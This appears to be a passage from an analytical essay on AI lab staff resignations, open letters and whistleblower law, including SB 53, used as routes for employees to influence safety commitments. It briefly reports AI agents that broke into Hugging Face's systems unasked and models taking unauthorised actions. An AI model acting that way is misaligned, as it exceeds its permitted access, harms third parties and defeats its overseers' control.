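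The number of signatures is weaker evidence for this reading than it looks. The staff were protecting their own shares as well as their company, and Fortune's reporter understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the petition. Some people may also have signed because almost everyone around them had.

Salib supports the opposite reading, that the staff overrode a safeguard. OpenAI had chosen directors without shares so that they could put safety before profit, and people who owned shares then helped force them out. He writes that the board did not trust Altman to be candid about matters relevant to safety. He concedes that the dispute could have looked like ordinary corporate politics at the time, but thinks that explanation became harder to believe once several safety researchers had left by May 2024. Vox suggested that the exit papers, which became public the same month,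 might help explain the board's complaint about candour.

These readings are partly compatible, because the directors may have been right about Altman and still have handled his dismissal badly. If the board had fully explained its decision, fewer employees would probably have signed the letter. But Microsoft's offer and the staff's shares would have been just as attractive, and the company might not have survived losing even 500 of its 770 people. The board could therefore protect the mission only when most of the staff agreed with the directors or had nowhere else to work, which is a serious weakness in a safeguard whatever one thinks of Altman.

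A credible threat to leave gives researchers power, whatever they want to use it for. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used one to bring back their chief executive, and they could have used it to demand a stricter safety commitment or a faster release.

Anthropic has since given its staff a formal role in disputes of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The company's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and other employees receive a special class of shares that vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust. Employees could help the founders overrule the Trust if they thought it too cautious, or refuse if they valued its caution. Unlike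 a threat to resign, these votes keep their force when models can do the employees' work, as long as the company still employs the people who hold them.

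## What resignations by safety researchers have changed

OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to resign, and hardly any of them had to leave. Researchers who think a developer is being reckless have more often had to resign. Between 2020 and 2026, some of those who did founded or joined a rival company, while others stopped building AI and began warning the public about it.

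### Leavers who founded or joined a rival

The departure with the largest consequences came at the end of 2020, when Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with a group of colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is very unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he cited distrust and dishonesty.

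The two reasons are connected, because arguing with people you don't trust is especially futile. In Hirschman's terms, Amodei chose exit because he expected voice to fail. But by 2026 OpenAI was his main competitor, so he had a motive to dwell on its faults.

Leaving OpenAI let Anthropic's founders write rules that OpenAI's management might never have approved. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI adopted a similar framework within months. The founders therefore influenced their old employer from outside, although nobody can know what they would have achieved by staying in senior jobs there.

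By founding Anthropic, the researchers who left had also given OpenAI a strong competitor. Amodei says a leading company can do more to pull its rivals towards better practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, mainly because of competition, which its own founding had intensified.

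Other researchers left OpenAI for existing companies. Jan Leike co-led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than all humans combined. He resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed him to Anthropic in August. Schulman said he wanted to return to hands-on research and concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He said a lack of support for alignment work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

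When a safety researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the industry keeps her skills, and Anthropic may make better use of them. But OpenAI loses someone who might have objected to its next decision.

### The count of OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers when he left in April 2024, gave the best-known figure for such losses. That August he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 remained. Besides Leike and Schulman, those who left included Ilya Sutskever, who led the superalignment team with Leike. Goldman also names seven other researchers who left.

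Kokotajlo's total was an estimate, made four months after he left OpenAI. His total depends on whom he counted as AGI safety staff, since OpenAI also employed people who worked on the safety of its existing models. He gave no figure for new hires. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing safe systems.

Even so, the loss looks larger than ordinary turnover. Fortune reported in 2025, citing SignalFire, that OpenAI's two-year staff retention rate was 67 per cent. If safety staff had left at that rate, about ten of the 30 would have gone in two years. By Kokotajlo's count, about 14 left in roughly eight months. The comparison is crude because the figures cover different periods and, in a group of 30, a few friends leaving together could change the result.

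The researchers' reasons for leaving are harder to establish than how many left. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone, but he suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready to handle it. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest. He also reported a chilling effect on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what could be published.

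Goldman lists ten departures besides Kokotajlo's, but reports public criticism of the company only from Leike. Schulman had denied that he was protesting. When Sutskever left, he said he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, though a month later he co-founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. Before late May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers also gave people a strong financial reason not to criticize it. The claim that nearly half of the safety staff left is therefore reasonably well supported, but the idea that they left in protest is one informed person's guess.

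Some AI researchers would not have considered the departures a loss. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who thought AGI was decades away and fears about it were overhyped. Rapid progress since then has made it much harder to hold that AGI is decades away.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig from OpenAI in the same week of February 2026, for reasons that had little in common. Journalists often mention them together because of the timing.

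Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left hoping to study poetry. In his farewell letter, which Gizmodo quoted, he wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises" and not only from AI or biological weapons. Gizmodo found the threat vague, and a footnote about a "poly-crisis" did little to clarify it. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic, where people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not name any decision he objected to.

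Hitzig, an economist, explained her resignation from OpenAI in the New York Times the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising revenue would put OpenAI under growing pressure to exploit what people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which had once promised its users control over their data.

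Hitzig was protesting a particular business decision. Sharma's letter reads partly as criticism of Anthropic and partly as an announcement of a career change. Neither resignation is good evidence that staff were leaving over the rules for catastrophic risk, although Sharma's came about two weeks before Anthropic published the revision that removed its promise to pause.

### Jacob Coxon's warning and the replies from inside

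Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he had moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, and he now intended to leave the industry.

In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed that no rival would act responsibly and that they therefore had to reach superintelligence first. He suggested that the remedy might have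 to include a temporary ban on making models more capable. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

The next day he gave an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain if its valuation rose. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried about the future because, in his view, a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models.

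Coxon's claim about Anthropic was a prediction based on the pressure he had seen at two companies. He was at Anthropic only briefly, for six weeks according to some critics, and he worked in pretraining. Both facts limit what he could have known about the company's safeguards.

Two senior colleagues then agreed with much of what he had said about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he considered the risk from current models low. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He added that developers kept building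 because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement, and nobody has a method for measuring such a probability. It was still news that the person in charge of alignment science held this view and would say so in public. In their replies, both men supported Coxon's account of the danger and of the race, but unlike him, they did not conclude that they should stop taking part, and they kept their jobs at Anthropic.

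Hirschman expected worried members of the best organisations to stay and argue, and Hubinger and Marks did. Coxon had already tried the stricter company, so he could only exit by leaving the industry.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the affair. paddo argues that earlier leavers had given much the same warning, but that Coxon's spread because people still at the company agreed with it. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

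That explanation is plausible, but Coxon had other advantages. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article 18 minutes before his first post, and several AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes, which suggests that he had prepared the launch. He also spoke after an alarming summer. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents, without being asked, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

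### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Between Coxon's resignation and the end of November, Anthropic took several steps:

- On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
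- On 15 October the company announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.
- On 19 October it published a roadmap with plans for a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).
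- On 30 November Amodei announced the six-week delay in releasing new advanced models.

None of these steps restored the promise to pause or came close to the ban that Coxon had suggested. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". On 13 September, paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement had required no sacrifice and changed nothing. Since then METR has started work and Anthropic has held back products, so the claim that nothing changed now looks too harsh if it refers to the company's conduct in general.

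Whether Coxon caused any of this is much less certain. Only four days passed between his posts and Amodei's essay, which is very little time to design a permanent programme for evaluators. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, and neither was a resignation. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought every developer should treat as if it had happened to them.

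Anthropic was also moving in this direction before Coxon left. METR had been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year. In late July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had called on Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI had then paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Later, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence added further pressure, because its signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

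Coxon may have affected the timing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described Anthropic as at the centre of a media storm when the essay appeared, and the company had good reason to respond quickly because it was about to sell shares to the public. Dated drafts of the essay, or messages between Anthropic and METR from before 8 September, would show how much Anthropic had already decided.

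The new access repairs part of the damage that resignations do. Evaluators who see what employees see can notice failings that outsiders would miss, and Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, so they have less to lose from bad news than staff do. Nolan reported that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. In practice, METR could state its main conclusions freely in November and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. The arrangement does not let evaluators veto a decision to weaken a commitment.

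### Whether departures came before weaker commitments

If safety commitments weaken because the people who object leave, the departures should come before the weakening. A few recorded cases seem to follow this order.

| Company | Departures | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sutskever and Leike leave in May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the superalignment team |
| OpenAI | About 14 of 30 AGI safety staff have gone by August 2024 | In April 2025 it allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
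| Anthropic | Few public protests before 2026 | By May 2025 its policy has a similar exception |
| Anthropic | Sharma leaves on 9 February 2026 | It drops the promise to pause on 24 February |
| Anthropic | Coxon leaves on 8 September 2026 | It admits evaluators from October and delays releases in November |

A table like this could have four explanations. Departures may cause the weakening, because fewer people remain to resist it. Researchers may foresee the weakening and leave before it happens. The weakening may come first, perhaps out of public view, and lead researchers to leave. Or something else, such as competition, may cause both.

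The closure of OpenAI's superalignment team is the best evidence that departures can cause change. OpenAI closed the team after its two leaders left, and a team without leaders is easier to close, though some members carried on with similar work in other teams. But the team was in trouble before they left. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share. When Leike left, he complained that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

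In Kokotajlo's account, the decline also came first. He had started to think about leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, and when three directors concerned with AGI safety then lost their seats, that "sort of sealed the deal". But he also left because of what he expected to happen, since he thought OpenAI would not be ready for AGI.

Sharma's resignation cannot have started Anthropic's revision, although the table shows that he resigned 15 days before the company published it. Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision since February 2025. At most, Sharma's departure removed one possible objector at the end of the process. He might equally have known the revision was coming and left because of it. His letter doesn't make clear whether that was his reason.

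Coxon joined Anthropic after the February revision had removed the promise to pause, so the revision can't be what changed his mind after he arrived. By his own account, he left because of what he expected competition to do to the company, which makes his the clearest example of a resignation based on a prediction. Anthropic has added checks since he left, but whether he was right will depend on what it does next.

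Competition as a shared cause fits the most evidence. OpenAI lost about half of its AGI safety staff in 2024 and Anthropic saw few public protests, yet by May 2025 both companies' frameworks allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. If departures were the main cause, OpenAI would be expected to have weakened its safeguards more than Anthropic did. Anthropic named competition as its main reason in February 2026. Coxon and Marks also named it, as did some of those who complained about OpenAI's turn towards products.

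Resignations can do harm even when they have the same cause as a company's weakened promises. Competition might push a company to weaken a promise, and the company might have kept it if ten people who would have fought for it had stayed. The public record can't show this effect, because it doesn't include the arguments those people would have made.

Better data would help show whether departures of safety staff lead to weaker safety policies or result from them. Each company would need to release the dates on which safety staff and other staff joined, changed teams and left, so that researchers could tell a safety exodus from general turnover. It would also need to release the date on which somebody first proposed each policy revision, not only the publication date. If objectors tend to leave before the first proposal, and opposition to it then turns out to be weak, their departures look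 like a cause of the weakening. If they leave between proposal and publication, they probably left because of the weakening. Confidential exit interviews could distinguish people who objected to a decision from people who feared a future one.

Even complete dates would not rule out a shared cause behind the departures and the weakened commitments. To do that, researchers would need departures caused by something unrelated to safety policy, much as Karadja and Prawitz used frost to study Swedish emigration. Expiring visas or a rival's sudden recruitment drive might serve. If a developer that lost safety staff in this way later weakened its commitments more than a similar developer that kept its staff, the departures would be the likely reason. Such a study could take a long time to find anything, because there are only a handful of leading developers and major revisions to their commitments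 are a year or more apart.

### The case for resigning and the case against

Resignations have given the public information it would otherwise have lacked. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms helped to expose them, and the company dropped them. This is the clearest concession any of these leavers won, but it changed the rights of former staff and left the safety framework as it was. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote to the sponsor of a Californian AI safety bill to dispute OpenAI's objections to it, which they could hardly have done while working there.

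Researchers who resigned have also built institutions, of which Anthropic is the largest. Beth Barnes, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, founded METR, whose evaluators now have access to Anthropic. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which publishes widely read forecasts of AI progress. These organisations can criticise developers for years, whereas most people forget a resignation letter within weeks.

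The third benefit is the hiring pressure Amodei described, which arises when recruits tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes the effect but doubts that the recruits' reasons are always sincere. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, so she may praise a practice she cares little about. The company she turned down then overestimates how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the results are usually good anyway. The pressure would fade, though, if rivals realized they could hire the same people by offering money.

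However, a company also becomes easier to run when its objectors leave. Kokotajlo warned in 2024 that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives. Each safety researcher who leaves shifts the majority view a little, and those who remain may come to find the company's position more sensible. The staff letter that needed forty names failed only because it had too few signatures. Kokotajlo describes a problem that is harder to reverse, in which fewer of the remaining staff want to sign.

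He regretted not leaving sooner. He thought that safety staff at OpenAI had already lost most of their influence, and if he was right, their departure removed little effective resistance. More is lost when safety staff leave a company whose managers still listen to them. Hubinger and Marks could confirm Coxon's account because they had stayed at Anthropic, and their positions made the confirmation hard to dismiss. As in Leipzig in 1989, the people who left and the people who stayed had more effect together than either group would probably have had alone. If Hubinger and Marks had resigned a year earlier, Coxon's warning would have been another from a former employee, and Anthropic could have answered it with a press statement.

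## How staff can object without leaving

Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon's warning in public and kept their jobs, but Anthropic had no duty to act on what they wrote. Employees who stay can object in several ways, which differ in what the company must do in response. It can ignore a private argument or an open letter, but an internal reporting line may oblige it to investigate and reply. Where the law protects reports to a public authority, an employee punished for making one can sue her employer. Employees with a vote or veto could stop the decision.

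No leading developer has publicly given its staff a vote or veto over changes to its safety commitments. Anthropic comes closest, because its employees' special shares might help settle a dispute with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but its staff have no vote on revisions to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Private argument

Karnofsky's year of pushing for a rewrite of Anthropic's policy shows that private argument can work. But he was in charge of the rewrite, and he was arguing to remove a promise. Employees who want a company to keep or tighten its limits have often had less success.

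Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, began objecting in August 2025 to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud-computing contract with Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she wrote to her team and asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She also posted links to news articles on internal channels, and those containing the word "genocide" disappeared under a rule against aggressive language. She resigned in October 2026.

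Staff also need to know about a decision before they can argue against it. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the American military use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports a DeepMind researcher's account that many colleagues had not heard of the deal, because Google never clearly told them about the negotiations or the signing. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over an earlier military project, said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Without those, employees who object can't easily find colleagues who agree.

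### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of Claude, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter to their leaders. The signers asked both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

The open letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signers withheld their names, and the organisers worked for neither company. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported that nearly 900 people had signed by 10 March.

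The letter was the staff's attempt to solve a collective action problem between their companies. Its signers believed that the government was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. If Google's managers could see that OpenAI's staff also wanted to refuse, they might worry less about refusing alone.

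Both companies signed anyway. Altman had told OpenAI's staff on 27 February that the company would keep the same limits as Anthropic, but within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, OpenAI made its own deal, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected. Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The letter may have contributed to that, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT and a senior employee had resigned. Google signed on 27 April, while its researchers were protesting, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported. Nearly 600 Google employees had signed a separate letter against that deal.

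Google's staff had won a similar fight in 2018. Thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and several people resigned. Google let the contract lapse. Current and former employees told Nolan that staff had less influence in 2026, partly because layoffs had made people more cautious and managers hoped that AI might replace some engineers. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

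In terms of the formal game, Google depended less on the objectors than it had in 2018, and few of them had credibly threatened to leave, whereas OpenAI's staff had done so in November 2023. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" asked their leaders to stand firm but didn't say what they would do if the leaders refused.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Five months later, staff at the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that their employers liked much better. It appeared on 28 July with 1,134 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August, Willison found 1,324 names.

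*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They thought the world might need more time, but that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone.

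Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that the signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race to survive, and John Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

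Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The letter has not yet led to a binding limit on any developer. Amodei adopted its language in September, but the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the same people shortly before the letter appeared, so it is hard to tell how much the letter added.

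### Whether the executives' signatures helped

Support from executives made *Pacing the Frontier* a stronger appeal to government. Staff could sign under their own names because an Anthropic researcher, for example, ran little risk by publicly agreeing with her chief executive. Politicians had reason to notice when the chief scientists of rival companies jointly asked for help. *Pacing the Frontier* also addressed the problem that had defeated "We Will Not Be Divided". A company that refuses alone may lose business to one that doesn't, but a government can impose the same rule on all of them.

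*Pacing the Frontier* was a much weaker check on any one company. Staff can't put much pressure on executives with a text that the executives have signed and, at OpenAI, helped to write. The signers also asked nothing of their employers, so there was no request for an employer to refuse. "We Will Not Be Divided" failed, but it showed publicly that Google and OpenAI had gone against what hundreds of their own staff wanted. A developer could train its next model as fast as possible without contradicting *Pacing the Frontier*, and could even cite its passage about competition as an excuse.

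The signatures may be more useful later, if a government proposes a way to slow development and a company lobbies against it. Staff can then point to their chief scientist's name on the request.

### From the "Right to Warn" to California's SB 53

Staff who want to reveal a danger, rather than just state an opinion, need more protection than an open letter gives them. In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind demanded such protection in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that existing law did not help because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, and the dangers that worried the signers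 weren't illegal.

The signers asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. If that failed, they wanted to be able to warn the public without retaliation. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. This made the letter less persuasive, though the agreements may have kept them from saying more.

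California met some of these demands in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the new protections fit with California's older whistleblower law.

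| Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A breach of the law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| An employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in the same group with authority to investigate |
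| A contractor or outside evaluator | Nothing under these protections | Nobody |

Nobody yet knows exactly who belongs in the middle row. A court might include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risk. Legislators removed contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities, from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law covers only people with Californian employment contracts, which leaves out DeepMind's staff in London.

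A danger counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

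To be protected by SB 53 when reporting a danger, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial. Coxon's warning in September would probably have failed to qualify on several counts. He predicted that competition would lead companies to cut corners, he worked on pretraining rather than safety, and he told the public. The law does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, however urgent the danger.

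Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which employees in the middle row can report anonymously. According to FindLaw's text of the statute, the company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with directors at least every quarter. It does not have to share a report with a director accused in it. This is close to the route to the board that the "Right to Warn" signers wanted. But the company runs the channel, possibly through lawyers who owe their duty to the company. LawAI also warns that if only a few people can use the channel, managers may be able to work out who made a report.

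If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps in cases like one Sayidali and colleagues describe from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Few people in her position could prove retaliation under ordinary rules, but SB 53 would help her only if she had reported a breach of the law or a danger of the three listed kinds. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million.

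### When breaking a safety policy is illegal

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Breaking the framework is therefore illegal, and any employee who reports it is protected. Before 2026, employees who saw their company break its own safety promise usually had no such protection, because the promise was voluntary.

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and a manager skips the test to meet a deadline. An engineer can report this to the Attorney General, and the company is not allowed to punish her for it. Now suppose the board first deletes the requirement and publishes its reasons. The manager can then skip the test legally, and the engineer has no breach to report, although the model is just as dangerous. To report the model itself, she would have to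 show that it posed a catastrophic danger, and she would have to belong to the group allowed to report such dangers.

SB 53 therefore helps staff enforce a commitment while it lasts but doesn't let them stop the developer from weakening or dropping it. Staff could not have used the law to challenge Anthropic's February 2026 revision solely on the ground that it weakened the company's promises.

SB 53 may not cover a promise that is still in force if it appears in the wrong document. An employee who sees a breach of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy would have to check whether the company's separate compliance framework contains the same promise. If it doesn't, she might still argue that Anthropic had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 also forbids. The law exempts false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

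A report may also achieve little. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic danger that involves no lawbreaking, and LawAI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such dangers.

### Europe and Congress

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, who in the San Francisco area often work in AI themselves. People may report to their employer or directly to a public authority. They may also go public if an authority fails to act on their report, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

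Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, which requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models. It covers a company's violation of its own safety policy only if the violation also breaches the Act. Most of the people who build the leading models work in the United States or Britain, so the directive helps few of them.

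The United States has been slower. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers even if the company has broken no law. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve its proposals before passing anything. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that in mid-September Congress had three other AI bills before it and no timetable for voting on any of them.

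Congress could leave staff with less protection than they have now. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state AI laws. If the final text overrode SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, Californian employees could no longer report a breach of that framework as a violation.

### DeepMind's staff and their union

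DeepMind's staff in London, who fall outside both SB 53 and the EU directive, have had to bargain for their right to speak. Many signed contracts that banned them for life from criticising the company. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. After Liguori publicised the clause, a Google executive told UK staff in November 2026 that the company would not enforce it against people who criticised Google after leaving. This concession makes exit a better way to protest, but it doesn't protect employees who want to criticise the company and keep their jobs.

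Some of her former colleagues are trying to win more lasting rights through a union. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. In a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, 98 per cent supported the request, Computer Weekly reported, but staff in general had not voted. Their demands included the return of Google's promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Google had dropped that promise in February 2025, and staff rarely seek formal power to restore a published commitment.

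Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily. After talks failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that about 1,000 employees would qualify for representation. Google says it has listened to both sides and acted in good faith.

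Organisers at Google DeepMind want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on technology that lets armies automate killing. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that, according to staff, management thinks a union could negotiate only over hours and holiday pay. British law partly supports management, because a union that wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee gains a right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but needs the employer's agreement to bargain over anything else. Even after winning a ballot, staff would have to persuade Google to discuss its military contracts, perhaps by threatening to strike. The two current employees who spoke to Steinhorn, whose newsletter favours unions, want staff to organise now, before the company can claim that AI could replace them.

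### What would give staff an enforceable say

In the earlier example, the board had agreed to reconsider its decision if 40 of its 100 staff signed a letter. Real developers have made no such agreement, so about a thousand signatures at Google did not oblige anyone to act. Three rights would bring staff closer to constitutional voice.

A developer could give staff notice of every proposed change to its safety commitments, with reasons, perhaps 30 days before the board decides. Anthropic currently promises only to publish a change by the day it takes effect, when it is too late for staff to object.

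SB 53 already requires large developers to give their directors staff reports of lawbreaking and catastrophic danger. Staff could use the same protected channel to object to a proposed revision, and directors would have to reply in writing before voting.

**A vote.** Staff could have the power to delay a change that weakens a commitment, or to block it.

These rights would give staff little protection if they appeared only in a policy the board can amend, because directors could remove them just before an unpopular change. They would need to be in the company's charter, employment contracts, a union agreement or law, so that an employee could ask a court to stop a change the board had made without following the procedure.

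A staff vote may be a weak check on a developer because staff own shares. An employee with $44 million of Anthropic stock might vote to drop a promise that could lower the share price. Suppose a developer with 1,000 staff wants to drop a promise to pause. If 450 vote for the change to protect their shares, 250 vote against it and 300 don't vote, the board wins and can tell the public that its own researchers approved.

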